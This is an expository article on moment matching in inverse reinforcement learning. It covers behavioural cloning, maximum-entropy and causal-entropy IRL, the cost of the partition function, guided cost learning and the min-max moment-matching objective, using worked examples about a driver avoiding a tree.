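# Moment matching in inverse reinforcement learning

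## Background on learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning covers all the ways a machine can learn a skill from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of it that infers, from recordings of an expert doing a task, what reward the expert was trying to maximise. Moment matching is one approach to IRL. It summarises the demonstrations as a list of averages, such as how fast a driver goes and how often they change lanes, and then looks for behaviour that produces the same averages.

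Learning from demonstrations is attractive because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs a weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply the weights, even though they could both drive. In practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want, and it is often much easier to demonstrate good driving.

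### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $P_0$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The MDP also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps, which may be infinite. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

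A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$p(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the trajectories it produces:

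$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when there are infinitely many steps. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in this example. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as an input and searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

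The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times a policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair. It equals the sum over time steps $t$ of $\gamma^t$ times the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by this measure, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function.

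The running example is a very small MDP. A driver approaching a tree passes it on the left ($x = -1$), drives straight into it ($x = 0$), or passes it on the right ($x = +1$). There is one state and one decision, after which the episode ends, so discounting has no effect and the occupancy measure is the three route probabilities. The expert goes left 60% of the time, straight 10% and right 30%. Like real demonstrations, these include mistakes. The mean of $x$ is $-0.6 + 0.3 = -0.3$. The mean of $x^2$ is $0.9$, which is also the probability of missing the tree.

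Entropy, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. A driver who always goes left has entropy 0, a driver who picks each route a third of the time has entropy $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the expert has about 0.90. Maximum-entropy IRL uses entropy to choose among policies that fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. The direct approach, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. An early success was ALVINN, a late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned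 to turn camera images into driving actions.

Cloning can go wrong even in a one-step problem. If the learner must output a single number for $x$ and trains on squared error, its best prediction is the mean, $-0.3$. The expert never took that route, which is closer to the tree than to the clear path on the left. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, describe the same problem in robot navigation, where experts pass an obstacle on either side and cloning averages the two. Their policy first picks a side from a set of geometrically computed candidates and then steers. In simulation it succeeded in over 95% of test cases, while four offline learning baselines succeeded in at most 43% in settings seen in training and 20% in new ones. The averaging comes from the single-number output, though, and a learner that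 outputs three probabilities would copy the expert's 60/10/30 split.

Compounding errors are harder to fix, and they get worse on longer tasks. A cloned policy trains on the states that the expert visited, but when it runs, its mistakes lead it into other states, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose that on the expert's states it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, that the loss at each bad step is at most 1, and that the learner may never recover from its first error. A first error at step $t$ then adds a loss of up to $T - t + 1$. Summing over the steps gives an expected loss of up to roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which quadruples when the horizon doubles. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this is about 5, whereas a learner that recovered immediately from each error would lose only 0.1.

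Such tasks are easy to construct. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses one called CLIFF, where a single wrong action puts the learner in a state it can never leave. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the discounted version of the bound, which multiplies the average disagreement between the two policies by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this expression equals 10,000.

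This quadratic growth may be less of a problem than the textbook account suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it, even one that can query the expert during training. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error of cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the horizon if the expert is deterministic, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and the same rule applies at every time step. If the policy may use an unrelated rule at each step, the growth is quadratic again, which reconciles the two results. It is also quadratic, in the worst case, for experts who randomise, as the driver does. In the 2024 paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward normalised, the learner's shortfall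 did not grow with the horizon.

Compounding error is a real risk, but it does not always occur. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will reach. One standard remedy is DAgger (short for data aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. This method requires an expert to be available to do the labelling.

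### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an MDP without a reward, plus the demonstrations, and looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the appeal with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at junctions the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

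The difficulty is that the demonstrations do not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, the expert's included, so the zero reward always fits. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies alone. So does a change that researchers call potential-based shaping. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an infinite discounted trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs,

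$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

and what remains depends only on the starting state, over which the policy has no control. More data does not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the result for a standard model of a randomising expert: even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to a shaping term of this kind. Adding a constant to every reward looks equally innocent, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, warns that it is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. An agent that can choose when to stop will dawdle if each extra step pays a bonus.

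Scaling or shaping a reward never changes which policy is best, so for many purposes we can ignore both. Gleave and Toyer point to a worse ambiguity, between rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well but lead to different actions. These rewards differ only in states that the demonstrations never reached, which is where the learner needs guidance.

A policy that mixes several routes is optimal only if every route it takes earns the same, maximal reward. The expert driver takes all three routes, so only a constant reward makes the driver exactly optimal. Taken literally, the IRL problem therefore has no informative solution in this example. One can instead model the expert as noisy, as maximum-entropy IRL does, or aim for something less than recovering the reward.

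That second way out rests on a distinction between two aims. One is to perform as well as the expert, as measured by the imitation gap, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the expert's unknown reward. The other is to recover the reward itself. The two often appear together in the literature, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes both from the paper that founded the subject, where rewards serve as models of human and animal learning and as a means of building agents that behave well. Modelling a person or animal requires the reward they actually have. For building an agent, at least in the environment of the demonstrations, any reward that leads to good behaviour is enough, and so is a good policy without a reward. Abbeel and Ng stated that their method might never find the expert's reward and that its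 guarantee covered only performance. The reward matters again when circumstances change, for example when the robot has a different body from the demonstrator and the demonstrator's best policy is no longer the robot's.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A learner can match a return it cannot compute if the unknown reward has some known structure. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear in a list of features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The designer chooses the feature vector $\phi$ (did the car collide, is it in the middle lane), and only the expert knows the weights $w$. Because expectation is linear, the weights come out of the sum:

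$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, or moments, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The policy's return depends on the policy only through this vector. If a learner finds a policy with $\mu(\pi) = \mu(\pi_E)$, that policy's return equals the expert's for every $w$, so the imitation gap is zero even though the learner doesn't know $w$. The learner can estimate the expert's moments by averaging over the demonstrations.

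Abbeel and Ng consider a policy that chooses between two policies at random at the start of each trajectory, $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, and follows the chosen one throughout. Its moments are $\lambda\mu(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\mu(\pi_2)$. A learner can therefore reach any weighted average of the moments of policies it already has, which matters when the expert is imperfect and no single optimal policy matches the expert's moments.

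In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem and used the term "degeneracy" for the fact that many rewards fit the same behavior. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed matching feature expectations instead of recovering the reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues observed that matching is also ambiguous, because many policies share the same feature expectations, and proposed using entropy to choose among them. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues recast a large family of imitation algorithms as moment matching and derived performance bounds that depend on which moments a method matches.

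### The policies that match the driver's mean

The tree example shows the ambiguity that Ziebart and colleagues had in mind. Let the only feature be $x$, so that the expert's single moment is $-0.3$. A policy matches this moment if its probability of going left exceeds its probability of going right by 0.3. Let $t$ be the probability of going right (not a time step). Then the probability of going left is $t + 0.3$, and the probability of going straight is $0.7 - 2t$. Probabilities cannot be negative, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.35, and each value gives a policy that matches the moment exactly.

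| $t$ | Left | Straight | Right | Mean of $x$ | Mean of $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 (the expert) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

All these policies are equally good if the driver's reward is a multiple of $x$, meaning that the driver only prefers one side of the road. But if the driver wants to miss the tree, the reward is $x^2$ and the policies differ greatly. The policy at $t = 0$ matches the mean perfectly and hits the tree 70% of the time, while the one at $t = 0.35$ never hits it and does better than the expert.

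Adding $x^2$ as a second feature removes the ambiguity. Its mean is $2t + 0.3$, which equals the expert's 0.9 only at $t = 0.3$, so only the expert's own policy matches both moments. Any reward on three routes has the form $a + bx + cx^2$, so a learner that matches both moments earns the expert's return whatever the driver wants, even though $a$, $b$ and $c$ remain unknown.

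## Where the partition function comes from and what it costs

Many policies match the driver's mean position, from one that hits the tree 70% of the time to one that never does. Maximum-entropy IRL selects the one with the highest entropy. This choice introduces the partition function, a sum over every trajectory the learner could produce, which accounts for much of the method's computation.

### Entropy as a tie-breaker

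Assume for now that every action has a certain outcome and that every episode starts in the same state. The actions then determine the trajectory, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a probability $p(\tau)$ for each trajectory. Let $f(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)$ be the discounted feature totals of one trajectory, and let $\mu_E$ be the expert's moments. The learner solves

$$\max_p\; -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1.$$

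Ziebart and colleagues argued for this objective as the cautious choice, because any other distribution with the right moments gives some trajectories extra probability without a basis in the features.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier. With a vector $\theta$ for the moments and a number $\nu$ for the normalisation, the Lagrangian is

$$L = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \nu\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

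Setting its derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \nu = 0$, so $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau)).$$

$Z$ is the partition function. $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return if the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, so the multipliers are also reward weights. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy, not from the moment constraints.

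### The gradient is a difference of moments

Substituting $p_\theta$ back into the Lagrangian leaves $\log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E$, which the learner minimises over $\theta$. If $\mu_E$ is the average over the demonstrations, this is also minus the average log-probability of a demonstration. Maximising entropy under the moment constraints and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations are therefore the same problem. The derivative of the log partition function is

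$$\nabla_\theta \log Z(\theta) = \frac{\sum_\tau f(\tau)\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)} = \mu(\theta),$$

the moments of the learner's own distribution. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then $\mu_E - \mu(\theta)$, the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Gradient ascent raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the learner does, and it stops when the moments agree.

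So maximum-entropy IRL already matches moments, and for linear rewards it has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's method. The partition function enters through the entropy, as this identity makes plain:

$$\log Z(\theta) = \max_p \Big\{\theta\cdot\mu(p) + H(p)\Big\},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. Delete $H(p)$ and the right-hand side becomes the best achievable return under the reward $\theta$, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no exponentials in it. With bounded weights, the learner is then minimising an integral probability metric, the subject of the next section.

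The likelihood view still makes sense when the reward is a neural network $r_\theta(s,a)$. The gradient is then the difference between the expected totals of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ under the expert and the learner. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy justification no longer holds for such rewards, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

### The driver again

With $x$ as the only feature, the partition function has three terms, $Z = e^{-\theta} + 1 + e^{\theta}$, and the learner needs

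$$\frac{e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta}}{e^{-\theta} + 1 + e^{\theta}} = -0.3.$$

Substituting $u = e^\theta$ gives $1.3u^2 + 0.3u - 0.7 = 0$, whose positive root is $u = 0.627$, so $\theta = -0.466$ and $Z = 3.22$. Gradient ascent converges to the same solution. At $\theta = 0$ the learner takes each route a third of the time, so its mean is 0 and the gradient is $-0.3$. A step of size 1 moves the mean to $-0.197$, and a second step moves it to $-0.262$.

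| Features matched | Weights | $Z$ | Left | Straight | Right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −0.466 | 3.22 | 0.495 | 0.310 | 0.195 | 1.03 |
| $x$ and $x^2$ | −0.347 and 1.445 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.90 |

Matching $x$ alone gives a learner that goes left, straight and right about 49%, 31% and 19% of the time. It hits the tree three times as often as the expert. If the driver's aim is to miss the tree, the learner earns 0.69 against the expert's 0.9, because maximizing entropy doesn't take the tree into account. Once $x^2$ must match too, the expert's policy is the only one that fits, so maximum entropy recovers it exactly.

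A 31% crash rate is a poor choice for driving, but it is the safest forecast of a driver about whom the learner knows only the mean. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove that the maximum-entropy answer has the smallest worst-case log loss, which is the average negative log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Here that loss is $\log Z - \theta\cdot\mu_E = 1.03$ for every driver whose mean is $-0.3$. A forecaster who predicts the policy that never goes right suffers an infinite loss the first time the driver goes right.

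### Random outcomes and causal entropy

Real actions have uncertain outcomes, so the learner controls only part of a trajectory's probability. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues approximated the trajectory distribution by multiplying $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$ by the transition probabilities along the trajectory and normalising the product. They assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

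That assumption can fail badly, as Gleave and Toyer show with a small example. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or take a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth $-100$. Without discounting, the safe path has weight $e$, the successful shortcut $\tfrac12 e$, and the failed shortcut $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$, which is practically zero. The plain model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time, although the shortcut's expected return is $-49.5$. With discounting, the safe path's reward counts for less because it arrives a step later, and the shortcut becomes the more likely choice once $\gamma$ falls below $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$.

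The plain model misvalues actions with several possible outcomes because it takes the logarithm of the average exponentiated value. For the shortcut, this gives $\log(\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 e^{-100}) \approx 0.31$, as if the agent could guarantee the lucky outcome by giving up $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ units of reward. Entropy over whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results even when the agent gains nothing from them.

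Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy instead. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given what the agent knows when it acts, and leaves out the randomness of the outcomes. The same Lagrangian argument then gives a recursion, worked backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$
$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a), \qquad \pi_t(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

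These are the equations of ordinary dynamic programming, except that they take a soft maximum of $Q$ over actions instead of the largest $Q$. Two actions with $Q = 1$ each give a soft value of $1 + \log 2 \approx 1.69$, where $\log 2$ is the bonus for keeping both options open. Each state now has its own partition function, $\exp V_t(s)$, which normalises the action probabilities there. The recursion takes a plain average over outcomes, so the shortcut has a value of $-49.5$ and the agent takes it with probability around $10^{-22}$.

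When transitions are deterministic, the causal version reduces to the plain one. Without discounting, $\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$ equals $r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)$. Summing this along a trajectory cancels every soft value except the first, so $p(\tau) = \exp(\text{return} - V_0(s_0))$ and $\log Z$ is the soft value of the starting state. The gradient is again the difference between the expert's moments and the learner's.

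Ziebart and colleagues compared the two treatments of chance in a simulated pursuit game that isolates the difference between them. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, and each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. The causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model that values outcomes in the plain way across all six settings.

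### Summing over trajectories

The driver's partition function has three terms. With five actions and 50 steps there are about $9\times10^{34}$ action sequences, too many for any computer to list. In small discrete problems the partition function can be computed without listing them, because trajectories share their later parts. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues sweeps backwards from the end, adding up exponentiated rewards state by state, and divides to get action probabilities. It then sweeps forwards to find how often the resulting policy visits each state, and multiplies those frequencies by the features to get $\mu(\theta)$. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) uses the same two passes in a version that also learns from trajectories of unknown quality.

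In 2008 this was enough for a road map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, although the researchers also restricted the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good routes to save time. The sum can also diverge when trips have no fixed length. For example, if a junction has three loop roads, each with a reward of $-1$, there are $3^n$ ways to drive $n$ loops, each with weight $e^{-n}$. Because 3 exceeds $e$, the total is infinite even though every loop lowers the reward. With a finite horizon or discounting, $Z$ always converges.

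Both sweeps need the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which a robot handling unfamiliar objects does not have. They must also visit every state, which is impossible when states are camera images. Even where the sweeps work, they amount to solving a full planning problem, which the learner has to repeat after every change to $\theta$. Gleave and Toyer write that computing $Z$ is as hard as optimally solving a reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus.

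Not all of this computation is due to the partition function. Abbeel and Ng's method has no $Z$, yet it also solves a decision process at every iteration. Any method that compares the expert's moments with the learner's must compute or estimate the learner's moments. A learner that can sample trajectories from $p_\theta$ can average their features and follow the gradient without evaluating $Z$. The partition function becomes a separate difficulty when solving for $p_\theta$ takes too much computation and the learner instead tries to estimate $Z$ from another policy's trajectories.

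### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, took that route in order to learn neural-network rewards on real robots with unknown dynamics. Their tool is importance sampling, which estimates a sum over one distribution from samples of another. Let $q(\tau)$ be the distribution of trajectories that the robot can actually generate, and let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the learned return (they write it as a negative cost). Then

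$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Each sampled trajectory contributes to the gradient in proportion to its weight $w_j$. The estimate of $Z$ is exact if $q$ is proportional to $\exp R_\theta$, since every weight then equals $Z$. But that choice of $q$ is $p_\theta$, the distribution the learner was trying to avoid solving for.

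Guided cost learning approaches it gradually. The robot runs its current controller and adds the new trajectories to a pool. The algorithm updates the reward using the whole pool, then improves the controller a little under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how far the controller may change. Earlier methods solved for a policy inside each reward update, whereas guided cost learning updates the reward during a single run of policy search, so the learner needs one long reinforcement learning run instead of hundreds of complete ones. Earlier sample-based methods had kept $q$ fixed, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues found in their experiments that adapting $q$ was crucial for good results on complex robots. With an adaptive $q$, a PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack.

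Suppose the driver goes left in a demonstration, but a small batch of samples contains only straight and right. Raising the reward for left by 1 then raises the estimated log-likelihood by 1, because no term in the estimated $Z$ increases to offset it. The learner can repeat this without limit. Finn and colleagues report that the objective frequently became unbounded in practice, and they fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the sample set. This requires a $q(\tau)$ for the demonstrations, which is unknown, so they approximated it with a single Gaussian. Dropping the weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good rewards.

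When a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a good reward, *Guided Cost Learning* lets the user discard the reward and keep the controller. The user has then estimated $Z$ only to obtain an imitation policy, which moment matching can produce without that estimate.

### Estimating an expected exponential

The unbounded objective is one result of a more general problem, which is that a sample can miss rare trajectories that dominate the partition function. Suppose one trajectory in a million has a return of 20 and all the others have a return of 0. The average return is 0.00002, and a sample that misses the rare trajectory estimates it almost exactly. But the average of $\exp(\text{return})$ is about 486, because $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, and the logarithm of that average is 6.19. A sample of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of missing the rare one. The estimated logarithm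 is then 0, and the sampled returns have no spread that might warn of the error. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes that the estimate in guided cost learning can likewise have very high variance if the sampler fails to cover some high-reward trajectories, and addresses this by drawing half the samples from the demonstrations.

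The number of samples needed depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p/q]$, which measures how far the sampler $q$ is from the target $p$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting about $\exp(D(p\,\|\,q))$ samples are both necessary and sufficient. For trajectories, the divergence adds up over time steps, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with trajectory length. If the divergence averages 0.1 per step, it reaches 10 after 100 steps, which requires about 22,000 trajectories. For 200 steps, the number is about 485 million.

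*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, shows that the variance of the weights, the usual measure of quality, can be infinite while this requirement stays finite. An estimate can therefore still be useful when the variance is infinite. But beyond the threshold, the theorem's bound on the error shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

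A cleverer estimator does not remove the difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, start from the observation that $N$ samples miss an event of probability $1/N$ at least a quarter of the time. If the exponential is large on such an event, the sample contains no trace of it. They consider lower bounds on the KL divergence that must hold with high confidence whatever the distributions are, and prove that with $N$ samples from $q$ no such bound can reliably exceed $\log N$. The result carries over to IRL. Put $h(\tau) = R_\theta(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$. The amount by which the learned model beats the sampler in average log-likelihood on the expert's trajectories is

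$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[h(\tau)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\exp h(\tau)\big],$$

which is exactly the expression that McAllester and Stratos analyse, and it never exceeds the KL divergence of the expert's distribution from the sampler's. Without further assumptions, then, 10,000 sampled trajectories cannot certify an advantage of more than about 9.2.

These are worst-case results, and guided cost learning works because a sampler that stays close to $p_\theta$ avoids them. The method then depends on reinforcement learning to keep the sampler close. Swamy and colleagues cite the difficulty of estimating an expected exponential as a reason to prefer moment matching, whose objective averages the reward function itself rather than its exponential. They suggest that this difficulty might explain why ValueDICE, an imitation method whose objective contains an expected exponential, can do worse than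 behavioural cloning on several benchmarks. This is a conjecture about other researchers' results, and they did not isolate the cause.

### What the normalisation is good for

This computation gives the learner a single randomised policy, because entropy is strictly concave and so only one distribution maximises it under the moment constraints. Abbeel and Ng's method, by contrast, may return any of many mixtures. The weights need not be unique, however. For instance, adding a constant feature to the driver's list changes $Z$ but does not change any of the three probabilities.

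The model also allows for mistakes, because every feasible trajectory has positive probability. A bad turn counts as evidence that the turn was only slightly worse than the alternatives, whereas a strict optimality model would give it zero probability. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step demonstrations of hovering. A margin-based method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations better than any alternative, performed poorly because no reward made those flights optimal. The best controller for the maximum-causal-entropy reward did better than the demonstrations under the true cost function.

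Because the probabilities sum to 1 over whole trajectories, a researcher can also score a model on data it has not seen. In the Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 road features to 20% of the usable trips from 25 taxi drivers and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. The maximum-entropy model gave the withheld routes an average log-probability of $-6.85$. A model that normalises separately at each junction scored $-7.91$, which makes a typical route about a third as likely. The gap was small in route prediction, where the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the other model.

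The rival method normalises at each junction by the value of the best continuation, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two share their first road, it splits the probability evenly between the two roads out of A. The separate route then gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because the soft value of the shared road includes an extra $\log 2$ for the two routes beyond it.

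Comparing goals is where $Z$ is hardest to do without. If each candidate goal $g$ has its own reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(g\mid\tau) \propto p(g)\,\exp\big(R_g(\tau) - \log Z_g\big).$$

Suppose a driver passes the tree on the left. One hypothesis is that going left is worth 1 and everything else 0, and another is that passing the tree on either side is worth 1 and hitting it 0. Both give the observed route a return of 1, so the return can't distinguish them. But $Z$ is $e + 2 \approx 4.72$ under the first hypothesis and $2e + 1 \approx 6.44$ under the second, so with equal priors the first has a posterior probability of 58%. A trajectory that satisfies a goal is weaker evidence for that goal when many other trajectories would also satisfy it. Ziebart and colleagues used the same principle to predict a taxi's destination from the first part of its route, scoring each destination by a ratio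 of two partition functions.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) gives an example in which ignoring this correction produces the wrong policy. An agent starts in state 1, and its goal is to reach state 2, where it will stay forever. One action keeps it in state 1, and the other moves it to state 2 with probability one half. The expert repeats the second action until it works, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it still spends two thirds of its discounted time in state 1. A method that treats visit frequencies as rewards therefore picks state 1 as the goal and stays there. The paper proves that an existing imitation method makes this error. That method is based on forward-backward representations, which learn to predict the states a policy will visit.

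Their own method accounts for $Z_g$ without computing it. They train a policy for each goal, sample trajectories from those policies, and train a network to predict the goal from the trajectory, so the samples already reflect the normalisation. The counterexample is not an argument against moment matching, because the failing method uses the expert's visit frequencies as a reward and never checks whether the resulting policy reproduces them. A learner that matches the frequencies must spend two thirds of its discounted time in state 1, which it can do only by trying to reach state 2 at every step, as the expert does.

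## The moment-matching objective

Removing the entropy term from maximum-entropy IRL eliminates the exponentials and leaves a comparison of the expert's and learner's expected returns. The true reward is unknown, so moment matching considers a class of rewards that the designer thinks possible and uses the one under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert.

### From an unknown reward to a worst case

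Let $\mathcal F$ be the reward class, and let $J_f(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the reward is $f$. The learner wants a small imitation gap under the expert's reward $r^*$, which it cannot compute. But if $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, the gap is no larger than the largest gap over the whole class:

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[J_f(\pi_E) - J_f(\pi)\big].$$

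The learner can estimate the right-hand side, because the demonstrations give $J_f(\pi_E)$ for any $f$ and running the policy gives $J_f(\pi)$. Moment matching chooses the policy that makes this bound as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[J_f(\pi_E) - J_f(\pi)\big].$$

The moment-matching objective defines a two-player game. The learner picks a policy, and an adversary picks the witness, which is the reward function that makes the policy look worst. If $\mathcal F$ contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the adversary can always keep the gap at or above zero. A learner that copies the expert exactly keeps it at zero, so the game has value zero. Swamy and colleagues add that for suitable convex classes, and a learner that may randomise over policies, the value is the same whichever player moves first. An algorithm can therefore search over either policies or rewards in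 its outer loop. If it stops early, with a worst-case gap of $\varepsilon$ per step on average, the imitation gap over $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$.

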